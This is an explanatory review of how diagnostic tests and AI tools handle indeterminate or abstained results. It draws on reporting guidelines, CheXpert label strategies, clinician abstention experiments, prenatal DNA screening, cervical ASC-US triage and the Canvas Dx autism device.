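STARD (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy) is a checklist for reporting studies like these. Under its 2015 version, authors should state how they handled indeterminate results from either the test or the reference standard. EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results*, the official explanation, encourages authors always to report the number of such results and the reasons for them, and notes that studies have reported frequencies of up to 40%. It lets authors choose whether to ignore these results in the analysis, give them their own category, or count them all as errors or all as correct.

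An extension for AI followed in 2025. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that involved more than 240 people and produced 18 new or modified items. The item on indeterminate results keeps its 2015 wording in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*. Other items cover how researchers handled missing data, whether the tool's outputs are stored and open to audit, and how the results compare with the reference standard in a cross-tabulation.

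For a tool that abstains, the most useful reporting requirement may be that a paper define and justify the result categories and state whether they were fixed in advance. Developers who choose the uncertain range after seeing the results can place it around the tool's mistakes, so the remaining answers will look more accurate than they would on new patients.

These rules concern disclosure, so a paper can satisfy the line on indeterminate results by stating "we excluded them". The checklist also does not explicitly require a row for uncertain results in the cross-tabulation. A reader who finds only two rows should check whether their total matches the number of patients who entered the study.

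Shinkins and colleagues found, across 22 reviews covering 1,156 accuracy studies, that only 35% of the studies had reported inconclusive results adequately. The share varied from 0% to 66% between reviews, perhaps partly because reviewers interpreted the requirement differently. Reporting was no better in later radiology research. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 studies that *European Radiology* published in 2015 and 2019. Fewer than 20% explained how they had handled indeterminate results, and fewer than 20% included the cross-tabulation.

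### When "uncertain" lowers the chance of disease

An uncertain result lowers the chance of disease whenever it is more common in people without the disease than in people with it. In CT urography, for example, scans were inconclusive for 6.8% of the patients with bladder cancer and 16.9% of those without, a likelihood ratio of 0.40. An inconclusive scan therefore lowered the chance of cancer from 19.8% to 9.0%, possibly because most tumours are fairly obvious on the scan, so an ambiguous appearance is usually harmless. Even so, 9.0% is nearly six times the 1.6% chance after a negative scan.

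An uncertain result can be evidence of disease when the disease itself makes the test harder to perform. In some prenatal blood tests, for example, a failed test can indicate a higher chance of a chromosomal disorder. Whether an uncertain result suggests a higher or lower chance of disease depends on why the tool abstains, and the reasons can differ between hospitals that use the same tool.

Suppose a second hospital writes very short notes for routine visits, and this leads the invented tool to abstain on 270 more of the 900 healthy patients, whom it would otherwise have called negative. There are now 20 people with the disease among 425 uncertain results, so the chance of disease is 4.7% and the likelihood ratio is 0.44. An uncertain result now lowers the chance of disease, but ignoring it would still be unsafe. The same 20 patients are in the group, and reading their results as negative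 would still raise the number of missed cases from 10 to 30. Finding them now takes more work, which matters when a hospital weighs the work of review against the harm of a missed case.

The chance that a patient has the disease after a given result also depends on how common the disease is among the patients tested. If the likelihood ratios from the first hospital held everywhere, the chance after an uncertain result would be 2.6% in a screening programme where 2% of people have the disease. The chance after a negative result would be 7.7% in a specialist clinic where 40% have it. A negative result in the clinic should therefore cause more concern than an uncertain one in the screening programme. In practice the ratios are unlikely to hold exactly, because a specialist clinic sees different and often more complicated patients.

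Some Scottish data show how much the meaning of "uncertain" can vary. In *Understanding the performance and reliability of NLP tools*, Casey, Davidson and colleagues (2023) tested programs that extract diagnoses from written reports of brain scans. One of them, ALARM+, labels each finding in a sentence as present, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. The researchers calculated its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, once counting only "present" as a stroke and once counting "uncertain" too.

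Counting "uncertain" as a stroke raised the score from 88% to 92% in Greater Glasgow and Clyde, the health board whose reports the developers had used for training. It lowered the score from 87% to 81% in Lothian, and from 92% to 80% among patients under 50. Counting "uncertain" as brain shrinkage made no difference in any health board or age group.

Some of these groups were small (Lothian contributed only 70 reports), so the exact differences are unreliable. The score also measured agreement with experts who had read the same reports and mostly marked phrases such as "may be an old infarct" as no stroke. When Casey and colleagues used a separate reading of the scans as the standard in a group of older patients from Fife, counting "uncertain" as a stroke changed the score by only one percentage point. The study therefore provides better evidence that the best way to handle "uncertain" varies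 with place, age and finding than it does about how many of these patients had actually had a stroke.

A hospital can fill in the six counts for its own patients if it applies a reference standard to people with every kind of result, including some with negative results. If it counts only the patients whom doctors chose to investigate, the sample will contain too many cases that already looked suspicious. As Stahlmann and colleagues describe, people with a positive result are usually the most likely to have their diagnosis checked, which makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

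The number of patients needed depends on the question. With the invented counts, the 95% confidence interval for the likelihood ratio of "uncertain" runs from about 0.9 to 2.0, so even 1,000 patients are too few to show whether the result raises or lowers the chance of disease. They are enough to distinguish "uncertain" from "negative", since the intervals for the chance of disease, roughly 8% to 19% and 1% to 3%, don't overlap. That comparison matters more for safety because it determines whether staff can treat the two results alike.

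### The same choice in training data

Developers have to decide what "uncertain" means before a tool reaches a hospital, because the records they train it on contain doubtful diagnoses. A well-known early example is *CheXpert*, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) wrote a program that used the radiologists' reports to label each of 14 observations as positive, negative or uncertain. The uncertain label covered both a radiologist's doubt ("may represent mild interstitial pulmonary edema") and vague wording, such as "heart size is stable", which could describe a normal heart or an enlarged one.

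For some findings, uncertain labels were at least as common as positive ones. Consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, was uncertain in 12.8% of the X-ray studies and positive in 6.8%. For pneumonia, the figures were 8.3% and 2.4%. The negative group seems to include X-rays whose reports never mentioned the finding, because the positive, uncertain and negative counts add up to the same total for every finding, with no separate count for unmentioned ones.

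The researchers trained the same type of image model with five ways of handling the uncertain labels: ignoring them, changing them all to negative, changing them all to positive, replacing them with a first model's estimates, or keeping "uncertain" as a third class. They then compared the models on 200 X-ray studies that three radiologists had labelled. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the finding above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

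| Uncertain labels in training | Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 |
| Set to negative | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 |
| Set to positive | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 |
| Replaced with estimates | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 |
| Kept as a third class | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 |

For atelectasis, setting uncertain labels to positive worked best, and significantly better than setting them to negative. Irvin and colleagues suggest that radiologists who write "possible atelectasis" are often naming the finding they think is most likely. For an enlarged heart, making uncertain labels a third class worked significantly better than ignoring them. Many of these cases were borderline, and a model trained without borderline hearts has little chance to learn to judge them.

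For consolidation, setting the uncertain labels to positive gave the lowest score, though the difference between the best and worst methods was not statistically significant. The paper's explanation is still plausible. Radiologists often write "atelectasis versus consolidation", which makes both findings uncertain. The expert panel often settled such cases as atelectasis without consolidation, so the same phrase tended to mean "yes" for one finding and "no" for the other. The paper's discussion describes setting the labels to negative as the best method for consolidation, but three other methods score slightly higher in its table.

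With only 200 test cases, the ranking of the methods is uncertain, and the researchers chose different methods for different findings in their final model. *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025) considers the same options, but describes "ignoring" as dropping every record with any uncertain finding. Irvin and colleagues skipped only the uncertain label, so they could still use an X-ray with doubtful pneumonia to train the model on a clear collection of fluid.

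A hospital choosing an imaging tool can ask its developer how uncertain training labels were handled for each finding. If the developer set them to negative, the model may have learned to return a negative result for borderline patients like those whose radiologists were unsure, and the hospital would see no abstention to follow up.

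## What do clinicians do when the tool abstains?

In a preregistered online experiment, 259 clinicians from nine US states left more disease untreated after an AI tool abstained than they had without any AI. The experiment is the most direct test of whether clinicians who know the tool has abstained decide as though there were no tool, as designers of selective prediction usually assume.

### An experiment on acute respiratory failure

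The experiment used 45 written cases based on real hospital patients from 2017. All the patients had acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer supply the blood with enough oxygen or clear it of carbon dioxide. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. A patient could have one, several or none of these. Participants read a shortened history, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, then judged how likely each cause was and decided whether to give the matching treatment (antibiotics, intravenous diuretics or steroids). The reference standard came from at least four physicians who independently reviewed each patient's medical record.

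Every participant judged nine cases, the first three without AI and the next six with a tool that scored each cause from 0 to 100. The tool made 135 predictions, three for each of the 45 patients. It was mostly right on 107 and nearly always wrong on the other 28. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. For the other 134 clinicians, they replaced those 28 predictions with a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table shows how clinicians handled the conditions covered by those 28 predictions.

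| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Wrong prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments (false negative rate) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments (false positive rate) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Clinicians who saw the wrong predictions gave more unnecessary treatments and missed more necessary ones. When the tool withheld those predictions, unnecessary treatment fell back to about its original rate, but missed treatments stayed high. Out of every 100 conditions that needed treatment, clinicians missed 31 without AI and 42 after an abstention, a statistically significant difference.

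Among patients who had the condition, clinicians missed treatment about as often when the model abstained (42%) as when its score wrongly indicated that they did not have it (41%).

It is less clear how far overall accuracy recovered. The 55% after an abstention does not differ significantly from the 62% without AI, but both confidence intervals are nearly 30 percentage points wide, so this is weak evidence of a full recovery. The researchers also estimated each row with a separate statistical model, and the figures in the last column are slightly inconsistent. If clinicians were wrong about 42% of the conditions that were present and 41% of those that were absent, their overall accuracy should have been about 58%, not 55%.

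An earlier version of the paper emphasised diagnoses, reporting accuracy of 66% without AI, 56% when clinicians saw wrong predictions and 64% when the tool abstained. It also gave the rise in errors in relative terms, as 18% more missed diagnoses and 35% more missed treatments. The 35% corresponds to the 11-percentage-point rise in the table, from 31% to 42%. The rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not statistically significant, so the evidence for a rise in missed treatments is stronger.

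Some other estimates changed more between versions. For the 107 predictions that were mostly right, the share of treatments that clinicians missed without AI is 29% in the earlier version and 15% in the current one. The exact figures seem to depend heavily on the statistical modelling.

The tool did help on those 107 predictions. Clinicians made the right treatment decision 76% of the time without AI, 81% in the group that saw every prediction, and 83% in the abstention group, which saw the same 107 predictions. Weighted by the numbers of right and wrong predictions, overall accuracy comes to about 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with the wrong ones withheld. Decisions at a hospital could therefore be better on average, but more disease could also go untreated among the patients on whom the tool abstains.

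### Why would clinicians treat less?

Perhaps clinicians read an abstention as a negative result, like the night doctor who wrote "AI screen clear". The researchers had tried to prevent this by having participants in the abstention group answer a question about what a deferral meant. The correct answer was that the tool might or might not consider the condition present, and that they should make their own assessment. Participants could also look back at the instructions at any time. A single instruction was evidently not enough, so changing the wording of the message may not solve the problem. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may have passed the check without fully understanding it.

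The treatment figures only partly fit this explanation. If clinicians took an abstention to mean a negative result, they should also have given fewer unnecessary treatments than without AI, but that rate barely changed (40% without AI, 41% after an abstention). False positive diagnoses did fall, from 27% to 21%, but the confidence intervals overlap so widely that the drop could be due to chance.

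Another possible cause is availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely when it comes to mind easily. Suppose the screen for a breathless patient shows a high score for heart failure, a low score for COPD and an abstention for pneumonia. The clinician, with heart failure in mind, prescribes diuretics and gives pneumonia little thought. The tool made 69 predictions for the 23 patients with a wrong prediction and still displayed 41 of them, so an abstention usually appeared next to at least one score.

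If availability bias is the main cause, a tool that looks for a single disease, such as the pulmonary embolism model, should not have this problem. Researchers could check by having the three-condition tool abstain on all three conditions at once. They could also compare abstentions shown next to a high score with those shown next to two low scores.

The researchers also suggest that abstentions make cases seem harder and lead clinicians to reason more slowly and analytically, which some research links to diagnostic errors. But participants rated these cases only slightly harder (1.27 against 1.17 on a four-point scale). Slower reasoning also does not explain why clinicians missed more needed treatments but did not give more unnecessary ones.

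### Weaknesses in the design

Participants always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness, practice or a gradual change in their willingness to treat could explain some of the difference. Randomisation guards against these effects only in the comparison between the two groups, which missed treatments at nearly the same rate. One would expect this if clinicians became less willing to treat in later cases, whatever the screen showed.

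Two results count against this. Clinicians who became less willing to treat would also have given fewer unnecessary treatments, but the rate of unnecessary treatment did not fall below the starting 40% in either group. On the 107 mostly right predictions, clinicians missed slightly fewer treatments in the later cases, although they had the tool's help in those cases. Repeating the experiment with the cases in random order would show how much of the effect comes from abstention.

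The setting was also artificial. The median participant in the abstention group spent 20 minutes on the survey, and no patient's care depended on the answers. On a ward, a clinician who is unsure about pneumonia can start antibiotics, order another test and change course the next morning. The survey recorded one decision per condition, so it shows how an abstention affects a first judgment. In a hospital, a colleague or a later test result would correct some of these omissions. But a busy clinician might pay less attention to the message than a survey participant did.

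Clinicians who had already used AI in their work seemed less affected. Their rate of missed treatments rose from 35% to 37% after an abstention, compared with a rise from 30% to 43% among clinicians without that experience. Experience may teach people what an abstention means, but this comparison is poor evidence for it. It was exploratory, the researchers did not test it for significance, and only 37 clinicians in the abstention group reported having used AI, 18 of whom said they used it rarely or never. The confidence intervals for the 37% and 43% rates overlap almost completely.

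Clinicians without AI experience also missed 43% of treatments when they saw the wrong predictions, so their difficulty was not specific to abstention. Longer medical training did not seem to help, since missed treatments rose about as much after an abstention for physicians (32% to 43%) as for nurse practitioners and physician assistants (31% to 41%).

### Studies in which withholding helped

People can also do better when they know that a tool has abstained. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) recruited 198 people online to decide whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each participant judged 80 photographs on which an AI model had deferred. Each photograph came with no message, a notice that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both the notice and the prediction. Every participant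 worked under all four conditions, which were randomly allocated to photographs. This avoids the problem of having the unaided cases first.

Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. The paper's averages imply about 56% with the model's prediction alone and 59% with both the prediction and the deferral notice. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants who saw the notice expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder, but the study did not measure viewing time.

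Concentrating harder can reveal a distant animal in a photograph, but it cannot give a clinician the result of a pending blood test. The task also involved only one question, so no other prediction could distract from it. The main results are for overall accuracy, which could improve even if people missed more animals, as long as false alarms fell by more. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their findings would hold for other data, other uses of AI or people with more expertise, although the two wildlife experts they tested also did better when they knew about the deferral.

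The wildlife study is also a more realistic guide to which predictions a tool withholds. Its deferral rule selected about 1,300 of some 150,000 test photographs, and the model would have been correct on 57.7% of them. In the respiratory failure experiment, only about 10% of the withheld predictions were correct, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which ones to withhold. A hospital uses its tool before the diagnosis is known, so the tool will also withhold correct predictions that would have helped the clinician.

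In the clinical results, withholding a wrong prediction raised treatment accuracy by 5 percentage points, from 50% to 55%. Withholding a right one would lower it by 5 points, from 81% to 76%, if clinicians went back to their unaided accuracy. In that case, withholding improves accuracy only if more than about half of the withheld predictions are wrong.

But clinicians did 7 points worse after an abstention than without AI. If the same happened when the withheld prediction was right, withholding it would lower performance by 12 points, and at least 12/17 (71%) of withheld predictions would have to be wrong for abstention not to make performance worse overall. With a rule like the one in the wildlife study, only 42% would be wrong. These estimates have wide margins of error, and they treat missed and unnecessary treatments as equally harmful, though often they aren't. They do show that the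 experiment tested abstention under unusually favourable conditions.

The usual argument for withholding predictions is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when it is wrong. In a study of knee MRI scans, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn anterior cruciate ligament in 200 cases, once with AI and once without, with 14 days between rounds. The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. But in 132 of the 8,000 assisted readings, a clinician who had been right without AI followed it into a mistake. These readings made up 45.5% of the errors made with AI. The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all denied that the AI had misled them.

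The researchers estimated that such mistakes would fall by 41.7% if the tool hid its diagnosis whenever its score was in a range where it misled clinicians more often than it corrected them. But no clinician worked with the diagnosis hidden. For each hidden diagnosis, the researchers substituted the clinician's answer from the round without AI, which assumes that clinicians respond to an abstention as if there were no tool. The respiratory failure experiment gives reason to doubt that assumption. The researchers also used the same readings to choose the range and to estimate its benefit, which tends to overstate the benefit.

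Newer work by Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence*, has the same limitation. It simulated clinicians working with an AI tool that withheld some of its predictions, so it cannot show how real clinicians react when a recommendation is missing. In the simulation, withholding predictions helped when the clinicians were more accurate than the AI, but showing all of them was better when the AI was more accurate. These results were largely consistent across different assumptions about how readily clinicians accept a recommendation.

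### Showing the uncertainty instead

A tool can also show a doubtful prediction with a measure of its uncertainty, as in the knee study. Next to each AI diagnosis, clinicians saw a colour and a confidence figure, based on how often the AI had been right at similar scores on 2,273 earlier scans. Before the test, the researchers warned them not to rely on the AI completely, particularly when its confidence was low. Clinicians were still less accurate with AI than without it when its score was between about 0.05 and 0.53. The confidence figure may have prevented some mistakes, but the study had no comparison group without it.

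In the wildlife study, adding the prediction to the deferral notice cancelled most of the notice's benefit. Participants were right about 59% of the time when they saw both, hardly more than with no message. The notice still seemed to protect them from the worst effect of a wrong prediction. On photographs that the model got wrong, participants who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with an average of 50.6% for the other three messages.

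People also followed the model most when they were unsure themselves. Seeing a prediction raised agreement with the model by about 12 percentage points when participants had little confidence in their answer and by about 5 points when they had more. A doubtful prediction may therefore have the most influence when the doctor is also unsure. This is a reason to hide it, although hiding it may lead to missed treatments, as in the respiratory failure experiment.

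The confidence a language model reports may be misleading. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of four model families whose reported confidence tended to be too high. Displaying an inflated figure could make automation bias worse.

The two main randomised trials of language models with doctors that Barone and colleagues describe provide no evidence on what physicians do when a model answers "uncertain". Both compared physicians' performance with and without GPT-4. In the first, 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases, and their median reasoning score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be chance. In the second, which had 92 physicians, GPT-4 raised scores on treatment cases by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case.

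### What nobody has tested in live care

No published study appears to have measured how clinicians respond when a tool they use on their own patients abstains. The experiments used past cases, photographs or simulations, and participants in the respiratory failure experiment saw abstentions in only three cases each. An emergency doctor might see several in a shift. With repeated exposure, the extra missed treatments could become rarer as doctors learned what the message meant, or more common as they learned to ignore it.

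It is also unknown whether giving a reason for the abstention would help. A message such as "uncertain: clotting test not back" is probably harder to mistake for a negative result than a general statement that the model defers, but the respiratory failure experiment used only general statements. No study has followed patients to find out whether an abstention delayed their treatment, or whether a colleague noticed the omission in time. Without such evidence, a hospital that sends abstained cases to a clinician for review should not assume that the clinician will find as much disease as they would have without the tool.

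A trial could address this by displaying the tool's output only in randomly chosen wards. In the other wards, the tool would run in the background so that researchers knew which patients it would have abstained on. They could then compare how many such patients in each group of wards had the disease and were treated late or not at all.

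## How do tests already in use handle inconclusive results?

For prenatal blood tests and cervical smears, two kinds of screening that long predate AI diagnostic tools, professional bodies have specified what to do after an inconclusive result. Canvas Dx, an AI aid for diagnosing autism, leaves more of that decision to the clinician, but several studies have counted its inconclusive results and checked how many of the children who received them were autistic.

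### Prenatal blood screening

From about the tenth week of pregnancy, a laboratory can screen for Down's syndrome and some other chromosomal disorders by testing the mother's blood. The blood contains loose fragments of DNA, known as cell-free DNA. Most of these fragments come from the mother, but typically about 10% come from the placenta, which usually has the same chromosomes as the fetus. Laboratories call this share the fetal fraction.

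A low fetal fraction, the share of cell-free DNA in the mother's blood that comes from the placenta, is a common reason for a test to return no result. A fetus with Down's syndrome has three copies of chromosome 21 instead of two, so its placenta releases about 1.5 times the usual amount of DNA from that chromosome. With a fetal fraction of 10%, the mother's blood contains 0.9 + (0.1 × 1.5) = 1.05 times the normal amount of chromosome 21 DNA, an excess of 5%. With a fetal fraction of 4%, the excess is only 2%, which is hard to distinguish from random variation. Many laboratories therefore report no result below about 4%, though some methods work with less. Damage to the sample or a fault in the analysis can also make the test fail.

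A failed prenatal DNA test can be a sign of a chromosomal disorder. Pregnancies with an extra chromosome 13 or 18, or with a complete extra set of chromosomes, often have small placentas that release little DNA into the mother's blood. But the fetal fraction, the share of DNA in her blood that comes from the placenta, also tends to be low in heavier women, whose blood contains more of their own DNA, and in women who have the test very early. A failed test is less worrying in these two groups.

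*Cell-free DNA Analysis for Noninvasive Examination of Trisomy* (Norton, Jacobsson and colleagues, 2015) reports how often chromosomal abnormalities occurred in pregnancies where the test gave no result. Of 16,329 women, 488 (3%) received no result. Thirteen of those 488 pregnancies (2.7%) had a chromosomal abnormality, compared with 0.4% in the whole group. The rate was 4.7% among the 192 women whose fetal fraction was below 4%.

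The test's reported sensitivity of 100% excludes women who received no result. The test detected all 38 cases of Down's syndrome among women who received a result, but there were three more cases among those who did not. If doctors had treated a failed test as reassuring, screening would have found 38 of 41 cases, or 93%.

In *Screening for Fetal Chromosomal Abnormalities*, the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (2020) tells clinicians that when a woman's screening test fails, they should explain that a failed test is associated with a higher risk of these abnormalities. They should also offer her further genetic counselling, a detailed ultrasound scan and diagnostic testing, which directly examines the chromosomes in a sample of the placenta or of the fluid around the fetus. Diagnostic testing carries a small risk of miscarriage, so the woman decides whether to have it.

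Two professional bodies have differed on whether to repeat the blood test first. A second sample often produces a result, particularly if the first was taken early, but waiting for it leaves the woman less time to consider her options. In 2016 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised against a repeat when the fetal fraction was low and the first sample had been taken at the right stage of pregnancy. Both bodies relied on observational figures for the risk, not on a trial comparing ways to follow up a failed test.

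An AI service may be unable to follow up this thoroughly. Only 3% of the women in the 2015 study had no result, so offering all of them a diagnostic test is manageable. A tool that abstains on a third of its patients would create ten times as much work. The laboratory can also measure the fetal fraction, whereas a language model's stated reason for abstaining may be wrong.

### Cervical screening

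In a cervical smear test, laboratory staff examine cells from the cervix under a microscope for changes that could lead to cancer. If the cells look abnormal but do not meet the criteria for a precancerous lesion, the laboratory reports "atypical squamous cells of undetermined significance", or ASC-US. If the sample has too few cells to read, the laboratory instead reports it as unsatisfactory and asks for another.

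Two experts often disagree about whether a smear belongs in this category. In *Interobserver Reproducibility of Cervical Cytologic and Histologic Interpretations*, Stoler and Schiffman (2001) had a second group of pathologists review 1,473 smears originally reported as ASC-US. The reviewers agreed with the label for only 43% and judged most of the others less serious. The ASC-US label is therefore rather unstable, like an abstention that a language model gives on one run and not the next.

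The usual next step is a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), the infection behind almost all cervical cancers. If the laboratory collected the cells in liquid, it can run this test on the rest of the sample. The woman does not need another appointment, and no doctor has to remember to order the test.

*Comparison of Three Management Strategies for Patients With Atypical Squamous Cells of Undetermined Significance* (Solomon, Schiffman and Tarone, 2001) reported the first results of an American trial that supports this approach. The trial randomly assigned 3,488 women with this inconclusive smear result to one of three strategies: immediate colposcopy (an examination of the cervix under magnification), an HPV test to decide who needed colposcopy, or a repeat smear. About 5% of the women had a severe precancerous change or cancer.

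| How to choose who has colposcopy | Women sent for colposcopy | Severe changes detected |
|---|---|---|
| Positive HPV test | 56% | 96% |
| Any abnormality on a second smear | 59% | 85% |
| High-grade abnormality on a second smear | 7% | 44% |

The HPV test found more of the severe changes than a second smear did when both led to about the same number of referrals for colposcopy, probably because it measures something different. A second smear is also judged on the appearance of the cells, so it can be wrong for the same reason as the first. The trial's researchers concluded that, over two years of follow-up, HPV testing was at least as sensitive as sending every woman for immediate colposcopy, with about half as many referrals.

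In later American advice, the *2019 ASCCP Risk-Based Management Consensus Guidelines* (Perkins, Guido et al., 2020) recommend colposcopy for most women with ASC-US and a positive HPV test. Those with a negative HPV test can usually wait three years for their next screening. The threshold for colposcopy is an immediate chance of at least 4% of a severe precancerous change or cancer. A positive HPV test with ASC-US puts a woman only slightly above that threshold, so if her previous HPV test was recent and negative, the advice can change to another test in a year. Women under 25 follow a different pathway because HPV infection is common at that age and usually clears up by itself.

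Laboratories also check whether they overuse the uncertain category by dividing the number of smears with atypical squamous cells by the number with a definite squamous lesion. They commonly treat a ratio above 3 as a warning. Suppose one laboratory examines 10,000 smears from general practices and reports 400 as atypical and 200 as lesions. Another examines 10,000 from sexual health clinics and reports 900 as atypical and 450 as lesions. The second laboratory uses the uncertain category more than twice as often, but its patients also have more disease, so both laboratories have a ratio of 2.

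A laboratory can have a low ratio without being careful, because staff could lower it by reporting doubtful smears as normal, which would miss disease, or as lesions, which would send healthy women for colposcopy. Laboratories therefore also check what share of their ASC-US samples test positive for HPV. If that share is far lower than at other laboratories, staff are probably putting normal smears in the uncertain category. An AI service could compare abstentions with positive results in the same way.

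Cervical precancer usually takes years to become cancer, so a woman with a false negative HPV test will probably have another chance of detection, whereas a patient with a possible pulmonary embolism may not. The trial also predates the spread of programmes that test for HPV first and examine the cells only if the virus is present. In those programmes an HPV test cannot resolve an uncertain smear, because every woman whose cells are examined has already tested positive for HPV.

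### Canvas Dx and the indeterminate child

Canvas Dx, made by the American company Cognoa, is for children aged 18 to 72 months whose development worries a parent or health professional. A parent answers a questionnaire and uploads two short home videos, which trained analysts score. A clinician answers a separate questionnaire. A machine learning model, which is not a language model, combines all the answers and returns "positive for autism", "negative for autism" or "indeterminate".

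In the main accuracy study, *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism*, Megerian, Dey and colleagues (2022) explain that the device abstains when the answers are not detailed enough for a confident result, for example because a child's signs are too few or too mild to point clearly either way. They agreed with the FDA that more than 65% of positive results and more than 85% of negative results had to be correct. They then tested thresholds with different abstention rates on the training data and chose a set that met both standards.

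This output was originally called "No Result" and is now called "Indeterminate", according to the FDA's April 2025 clearance summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Canvas Dx*. The new name is probably safer, since "no result" could also describe a video that failed to upload. When the FDA first authorised the device, it listed the absence of a result among the possible causes of a wrong or delayed diagnosis.

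There is no equivalent of the HPV test for a child whose result is indeterminate. The FDA requires the labelling to help clinicians interpret every output and to state that the device cannot make a diagnosis alone. After an indeterminate result, the clinician has to continue the assessment or refer the child to a specialist. *Digital Health Technologies*, from the American insurer BlueCross BlueShield of South Carolina, says it is unclear how the device fits into existing care and which referrals should follow.

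The study by Megerian and colleagues covered 425 children, whom specialists diagnosed without seeing the device's output:

| Device output | Autism | No autism | Share with autism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 80.8% |
| Indeterminate | 58 | 232 | 20.0% |
| Negative | 1 | 56 | 1.8% |

An indeterminate result lowered a child's chance of autism from 28.7% to 20%, whereas a failed prenatal test raises the chance of the condition it tests for. But the chance of autism was still 11 times as high as after a negative result. Nearly half of the autistic children were in the indeterminate group, so a clinic that read "indeterminate" as "not autistic" would have missed 59 children instead of one. Most of the 232 children in this group who were not autistic also needed help, because 206 of them had a different developmental or behavioural condition.

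Megerian and colleagues state that without the indeterminate option, sensitivity would fall from 98.4% to 51.6% and specificity from 78.9% to 18.5%. They get the lower figures by counting every abstention as a mistake. A device that had to answer would correctly classify some of the children it now abstains on, so the comparison overstates the benefit of abstaining.

The device's indeterminate results also did not clearly match the specialists' uncertainty. Among autistic children, the diagnosing specialist was completely certain in 71% of cases when the device's result was positive and in 64% when it was indeterminate, a difference that could easily be chance. An indeterminate result therefore does not necessarily mean an experienced clinician will find the child hard to diagnose.

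### Why the device now answers more often

Canvas Dx gave a positive or negative result to 31.8% of the children in the first study. Cognoa later analysed the first 254 prescriptions that clinicians filled after the device went on sale, and found that 63.0% led to a positive or negative result. *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device into the ECHO Autism* (Sohl, Linstead and colleagues, 2025) reported a rate of 52.5% in the ECHO Autism programme, which trains primary care doctors to diagnose autism. *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026) reported 78.6% at a specialist clinic in Washington, DC.

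Both the thresholds and the patients changed. *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses* dates a change in thresholds to 2023 and describes it as increasing the number of definite results without altering accuracy. Sohl and colleagues place the change after their own study, so their 52.5% reflects the older thresholds. The new patients were also more likely to be autistic, and the device has always answered more often for autistic children:

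| Children studied | Share with autism | Definite result, all | Definite result, autistic | Definite result, not autistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study (425) | 28.7% | 31.8% | 52.5% | 23.4% |
| Primary care (80) | 60.0% | 52.5% | 83.3% | 6.3% |
| Early prescriptions (254) | 54.7% | 63.0% | 79.9% | 42.6% |
| Specialist clinic (28) | 67.9% | 78.6% | 89.5% | 55.6% |

The higher share of autistic children explains roughly 8 of the 31 percentage points between 31.8% and 63.0%. If the device had kept its original rates of 52.5% for autistic children and 23.4% for the others, it would have given a definite result for (0.547 × 52.5%) + (0.453 × 23.4%), or about 39%, of the 254 later children. Applying the later rates to the original mix of children instead gives an estimate of about 10 points.

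That leaves 21 to 24 points, but the new thresholds may not account for all of them. In primary care, the device gave a definite result to 83% of the autistic children under the old thresholds, about the same as the 80% among the later prescriptions. The autistic children in both groups may have had more obvious signs than those in the first study. If that explained the whole rise among autistic children, and the thresholds explained the whole rise among the others, the thresholds would account for only about 9 points. Some of the 254 results may also have used the old thresholds. Applying both sets of thresholds to the same children would give a much better estimate of their effect.

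Cognoa tried a range of thresholds on the 254 children to see how giving more definite results would affect accuracy. At the thresholds in use, 150 of the 160 definite results (94%) were correct. Looser thresholds would have produced 45 more definite results, but only 29 of them (64%) would have been correct. Of the 16 errors, 13 would have been false positives and three would have been negative results for autistic children. To avoid all errors, the device would have had to give no definite result for nearly four fifths of the children.

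The maker can therefore choose the abstention rate within a wide range. The Innolitics copy of the 2025 clearance includes a plan that lets Cognoa adjust the thresholds or retrain the model, within agreed limits, without a new FDA submission. Such an update could change the chance that a patient with an "indeterminate" result has autism, so a clinic should know which version produced its results.

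### What clinicians did with indeterminate children

In the primary care study by Sohl and colleagues, seven doctors saw 80 children for an initial visit, completed their part of the device's questionnaire and made a diagnosis at a second visit. The device abstained on 38 of the children. The doctors diagnosed autism in eight of these and ruled it out in the other 30, using their own observations, the child's history and the standard diagnostic criteria.

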